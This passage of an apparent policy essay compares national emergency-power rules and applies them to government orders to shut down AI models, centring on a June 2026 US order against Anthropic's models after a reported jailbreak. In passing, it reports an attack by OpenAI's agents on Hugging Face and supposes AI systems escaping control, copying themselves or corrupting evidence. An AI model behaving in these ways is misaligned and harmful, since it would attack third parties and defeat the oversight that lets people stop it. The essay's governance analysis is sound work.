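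- **The Defense Production Act (1950)** lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government might argue that it can therefore direct computing power away from a dangerous model. But Congress wrote the act mainly to get things produced, not to stop them. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make developers report on their most powerful models, an order that Trump revoked in 2025.
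- **The Communications Act (1934)** lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Whether that includes a data centre is uncertain.

The safeguards in these laws are fairly weak. The president can declare an emergency under the 1977 act without a vote of Congress. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, so the person who holds the powers also decides whether to keep them. Congress can pass a resolution to end it, but the president can veto the resolution. The emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

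Britain's general emergency law is stricter. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. Those regulations can prohibit specified activities, so ministers might already be able to order a shutdown, despite Sobel's claim that no such power exists. But the regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Sobel's clause would be quicker to use because it was written for AI, but it would have neither limit.

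### Preparedness in China and elsewhere

China has started to plan for AI emergencies, but mostly through guidance rather than binding rules. In February 2025 its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) reviewed the country's rules in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* and found that preparation for catastrophic risks remains underdeveloped.

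China requires providers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A 2025 standard lists 31 risks to test for, but they mostly concern content, discrimination, individual rights and reliability. Voluntary guidelines from September 2025 set out four stages of emergency response, from prevention to recovery, and four levels of severity.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and adopt frontier safety policies, which commit a company in advance to specific safeguards if a model becomes dangerous enough. They acknowledge that such policies depend on good tests and on companies keeping their promises. Of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, eight had not done so, including all three from China.

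The study focuses on preventing emergencies, so it covers less about who should be able to order a shutdown. Chinese regulators have shown they can act quickly. In early 2026 they restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns. An alliance of Chinese AI companies also told organisations to be ready to shut down any abnormal behaviour.

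The European and American rules in the study deal mainly with safety plans and incident reports. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident that could justify an immediate shutdown, so a government relying on those reports might learn of an emergency two weeks late.

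## How far does the constitutional record apply to an AI emergency?

The constitutional record is a good guide to keeping an AI shutdown order from lasting too long. It is less helpful in deciding who may issue the order at short notice, because most of the safeguards in the record take weeks to operate and an AI system can do damage in hours. It also offers little guidance for cases where a company, not a government, controls whether the system is shut down.

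### One order under six sets of rules

Suppose that at 02:00 on 1 March a minister orders a company to shut down a widely used AI model. The minister keeps the order in force until 1 August and meanwhile extends it to rival companies. The table shows how six sets of constitutional rules would apply if the order were a declaration of emergency. An outside check is one made by someone outside the government, so Cabinet approval does not count. The table leaves out the courts because nobody can calculate when a judge would rule.

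| Rules | First outside check | Does it bind? | If the checker does nothing | Other checks before 1 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France 1958 | Before 02:00: the Constitutional Council gives its opinion | No | The order continues | The Council advises on each new measure |
| France 2008 | The same | No | The order continues | From 31 March, 60 deputies or senators can request a public opinion; from 30 April the Council must give one |
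| India before the 1978 reform | By the end of April: a simple majority in both Houses | Yes | The order lapses | None once Parliament has approved |
| India after the 1978 reform | By the end of March: a two-thirds vote in both Houses | Yes | The order lapses | The Lok Sabha can end it at any time, and a tenth of its members can force a sitting within 14 days |
| Germany 1968, normal procedure | Before 02:00: two-thirds of the Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent | Yes | The order never takes effect | The two chambers can end the emergency or cancel the order |
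| Germany 1968, sudden attack | As soon as the two chambers can meet | Yes | The order continues | The same |
| South Korea | As soon as the Assembly can vote: 04:35 at the pace of 2024 | Yes, but with no deadline | The order continues | The Assembly can vote at any time |

Only Germany's normal procedure would stop the minister at 02:00, whether or not there was a good reason to act. Even if the Bundestag could not meet, at least 25 members of the Joint Committee would have to agree first.

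In 2024 South Korea's president took almost three and a half hours to obey the Assembly's vote to lift martial law, so on the same timings the AI model would be restored at about 08:00. But the president only has to notify the Assembly, so the order stands if members do nothing (Library of Congress, 2024). That December an opposition legislator proposed requiring the Assembly's approval to declare or extend martial law (Asia Business Daily, *Kwon Hyangyeop Proposes 'Unconstitutional Martial Law Prevention Act'*).

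Only the Indian rules end an order already in force if nobody acts, but their six-month limit suits a war better than a shutdown. In this case, Parliament would have to vote only once. If both Houses approved the order on 31 March, the reformed rules would not require renewal until the end of September, two months after the minister had dropped it. De Gaulle's use of emergency powers in 1961, which lasted five months, would also have needed only one vote.

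None of the six sets of rules requires a new binding vote before the minister extends the order to rivals. In France the minister would have to consult the Council again. In Germany the two chambers can cancel a single government measure, according to the text on Legislationline, so they could lift the order on the rivals and leave the first model switched off. India's Lok Sabha would have to end the whole emergency to lift the order on the rivals.

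The extension might be justified, since rivals could develop the same dangerous capability within five months. But that would be a new fact about each company, which a minister should have to establish separately.

### The first hours and the later months

A law on AI emergencies has to authorise someone to act in the first hours. It also has to prevent the emergency order from continuing for months without good reason. Governments have abused emergency powers in both periods.

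| Emergency | First days | Later |
|---|---|---|
| France 1961 | No clear abuse | De Gaulle kept his powers through a quiet summer, stopped deputies from legislating in September and extended internment into 1962 |
| India 1975–77 | Gandhi bypassed the Cabinet, jailed opponents, censored the press and suspended detainees' right to go to court | Her government changed the constitution, postponed the election and ran the sterilisation campaign |
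| South Korea 2024 | Yoon sent troops to the Assembly, banned political activity and ordered arrests | The Assembly had already ended martial law |

The later abuses often had little to do with the original danger. On 1 November 1976, 16 months after Gandhi's declaration and long after the protests of June 1975 had ended, the Lok Sabha was debating a constitutional amendment that dealt partly with sending the central government's armed forces into the states. One member, N. Sreekantan Nair, wanted to require a two-thirds vote in both Houses first (Parliament of India, 1976).

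The early abuses were dangerous mainly because the powers allowed arrests, censorship and the use of troops, which can disable a legislature before it votes. A minister who can only switch off an AI system has none of these powers, so the case for requiring a vote first is weaker.

It also matters whether an order can be reversed. Unlike a year in detention, a shutdown can be, because the company can switch the model back on. Deleting a model's weights or records may be irreversible, so an emergency power for the first hours should not include it. Current AI rules rarely deal with such questions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could restart.

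Germany's emergency constitution offers a possible model for the first hours of an AI emergency. If the federal authorities cannot act and the danger requires action, a state government may take certain measures in its own area, which the federal government can cancel at any time. An AI law could similarly let a duty officer order a stop that more senior officials could reverse within minutes.

### The shutdown of June 2026

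The American export controls on Anthropic's models are a real case to compare with this hypothetical one. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of cyber-defence partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Two days later Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards.

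The government moved quickly. According to a source at Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

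Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. He considers the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. The order had lasted 18 days, shorter than the French 30-day period and both of the Indian approval periods, so none of those deadlines would have forced a check before it ended. Germany's normal procedure would have required a vote beforehand, and legislators in Germany, South Korea or India after 1978 could have voted to end the order within the 18 days. ARI's proposed 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 June.

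Even 18 days was long enough to cause harm. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. The historical case for time limits therefore applies to AI shutdowns, but drafters need to set those limits in days instead of months.

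### Speed and evidence

The historical case for approval in advance is weaker when an AI danger moves faster than any vote. South Korea's Assembly acted about as fast as a legislature can and still needed more than two and a half hours. Perez argues that existing institutions are weak against catastrophes that unfold too quickly for courts or agencies to build a record.

An early order may also achieve much more than a late one. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems confined to data centres. If a system has spread beyond them, officials must first find the hardware it is running on.

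But a faster order would not always help. Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from, and according to Perez, OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until four days later. Until then, even a minister with unlimited powers would not have known which company to give the order to.

Secret evidence is an old problem. India's government hid its reasons for detaining people, and French officials relied on unsigned intelligence memos after 2015. With AI, however, a company may hold most of the evidence and have a large financial interest in how officials interpret it. Perez adds that a capable AI agent could corrupt the evidence.

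The two sides in June disagreed about basic facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings. A legislature voting that weekend would have had to decide whether to believe an administration already in conflict with the company or a company that was losing sales.

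This strengthens the historical lesson that whoever checks an emergency power should be independent of whoever uses it. It also makes it less likely that a legislature or court could do the checking without technical help. Rasser proposes a new agency that would test models before release. It could then check a specific claim within 72 hours, because it would already know how the model normally behaves. The existing US testing centre has completed more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff. Critics also doubt its independence, because the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will.

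### What a shutdown harms

A shutdown order mainly affects an AI company and its users, which weakens the comparison with India, where Gandhi imprisoned opponents who could have voted or campaigned against her. A company under a shutdown order can still hire lawyers and talk to the press, and the legislature can still meet.

The order could nevertheless punish a critic. Rasser recounts that Anthropic had asked for restrictions on the use of its models, and that the Pentagon responded in March 2026 by declaring the company a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein writes that the June order could look to Anthropic like part of a vindictive campaign. Rasser says his case for reform does not depend on the order being vindictive, since even a sound technical case needs a proper process.

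Companies that fear further retaliation may not go to court. One person told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House", and the first lawsuit came from a customer, not from Anthropic. The AI Kill Switch Act would let only the company subject to an order challenge it, so an unlawful order might go unchallenged.

A shutdown might also restrict speech if many people used the model to find or write political information. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the US First Amendment probably protects what people write with a language model, but they expect courts to allow a licensing scheme for releasing models. They think a ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

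Switching off a system can be dangerous. Perez contrasts an escalator, which people can usually stop safely, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the leak it is meant to prevent. According to CEPA, the June order "ended up hurting cyber defenders". It also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, which could have excluded some of the people needed to fix the problem.

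The June order does not appear to have stopped any court or legislature from working. But if these bodies come to depend on AI for research, translation or filing, a minister who shuts it down could slow their review of the shutdown. This strengthens the German lesson about protecting the bodies that check emergency powers. In a state of defence, Germany's Constitutional Court can itself take the measures it needs to keep working until a law provides for them. Perez recommends fallbacks that do not rely on AI, and courts and legislatures would need them in place before an emergency began.

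### When the company holds the switch

Constitutional emergency clauses limit governments, but a developer can usually withdraw its model from everyone without declaring an emergency, giving reasons or holding a vote. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that policymakers misunderstand advanced AI when they treat it as just another product or piece of infrastructure. It describes some AI systems as centres of power alongside people, the state and companies, and calls for checks and balances among all four.

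Private control of AI systems weakens the historical lesson more than any other difference. Rules modelled on Article 16 or Article 352 would do nothing about a company that shut down a service a hospital needed, or refused to shut down a dangerous one.

Failure to stop a harmful AI system seems common. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped an informational, economic or social harm, they usually lacked the legal authority. With physical harms and AI agents, the technical means were usually missing. A new emergency power would therefore do little about a dangerous agent unless the law also made companies build a way to stop it.

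Governments can also avoid the checks on their own power by acting through the private companies that control AI. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. Because the company complied voluntarily, there was no order that a court could review or that could lapse on a set date. France and India both had easier powers available when their emergency clauses were hard to use. An informal request to an AI company is easier still, which supports the earlier lesson that limits on one power may leave others untouched.

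### The case for strict limits

Every AI model has weaknesses, so a government that wants to shut one down will usually find a reason. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* warns of a kill switch that officials could use whenever anyone reported a vulnerability. In June the process began with a private report from Amazon, which Rasser describes as a competitor of Anthropic. The government published no findings, and no independent body confirmed the claim before the models went offline.

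Officials also have little reason to admit that a danger has passed. If they lift an order and something goes wrong, people will blame them, while the burden of keeping it falls on others. De Gaulle in the summer of 1961 and India's government after the 1971 war both kept powers they hardly needed. A minister under pressure from a frightened public could easily do the same with an AI order.

Rasser would therefore put the burden of proof on the government. After a 72-hour review, officials could issue a temporary order, but they would need independent validation and a written decision within 30 days. If they missed a deadline, the order would lapse. In the hypothetical case, the minister would have to justify the first shutdown by about the end of March, and could not use the March emergency to keep it in place until August. Officials would also have to choose a proportionate remedy, such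 as a software patch for a narrow jailbreak or restricted access for a more serious one.

Strict limits might even make people more willing to grant the power. In June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as it followed a transparent process set by statute. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the order, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory independent testing.

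Some critics would go further and do without a kill switch. A group of lawyers and technologists writing for the University of Florida (2026) argue that mandatory switches would create new problems and that regulators should focus on testing, secure design and resilience.

### The case that strict limits would come too late

Governments often act only after a disaster. Mark and Scher note that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after a 1956 mid-air collision, and passed major financial reform only after the 2008 crisis had pushed unemployment to its peak. People could recover from those disasters and learn from them, but they may not be able to recover if an AI system more capable than they are escapes their control.

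If a danger is new, the first conclusive proof of it may be the catastrophe itself, so strict rules on evidence could defeat the purpose of an emergency power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the White House must be able to take a model offline and should get some deference when it asserts an emergency. He says this even though he thinks the June order was foolish and there had been no real jailbreak.

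Automatic expiry is also riskier for AI than for past emergencies. Prisoners go free when a detention power lapses, but the lapse of a shutdown order may allow a system that might kill thousands of people to start running again, perhaps only because a court was slow or a legislature was deadlocked. Companies with large sums at stake would have a strong incentive to delay the decision past the deadline. An official who expected this might hesitate to use the power at all.

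The required procedure can also make an emergency power useless. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted this for hijacked aircraft, but a society facing an AI system that copies itself might not accept it.

These arguments are strongest for the first hours. Within a few weeks, a legislature can pass an ordinary law to keep a particular system switched off. In 1977, West Germany's legislature took less than a month to pass a law that provided a legal basis for isolating prisoners. The fear of acting too late therefore does little to justify a five-month order that nobody outside the government has approved.

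If a legislature deadlocks over whether a system is dangerous, either the system restarts without anyone having shown that it is safe, or the minister's order continues without approval. The record of detention in India supports ending the power in such a case. But it cannot settle the matter for AI, because releasing a detainee is much less risky than restarting a system that might be impossible to stop again.
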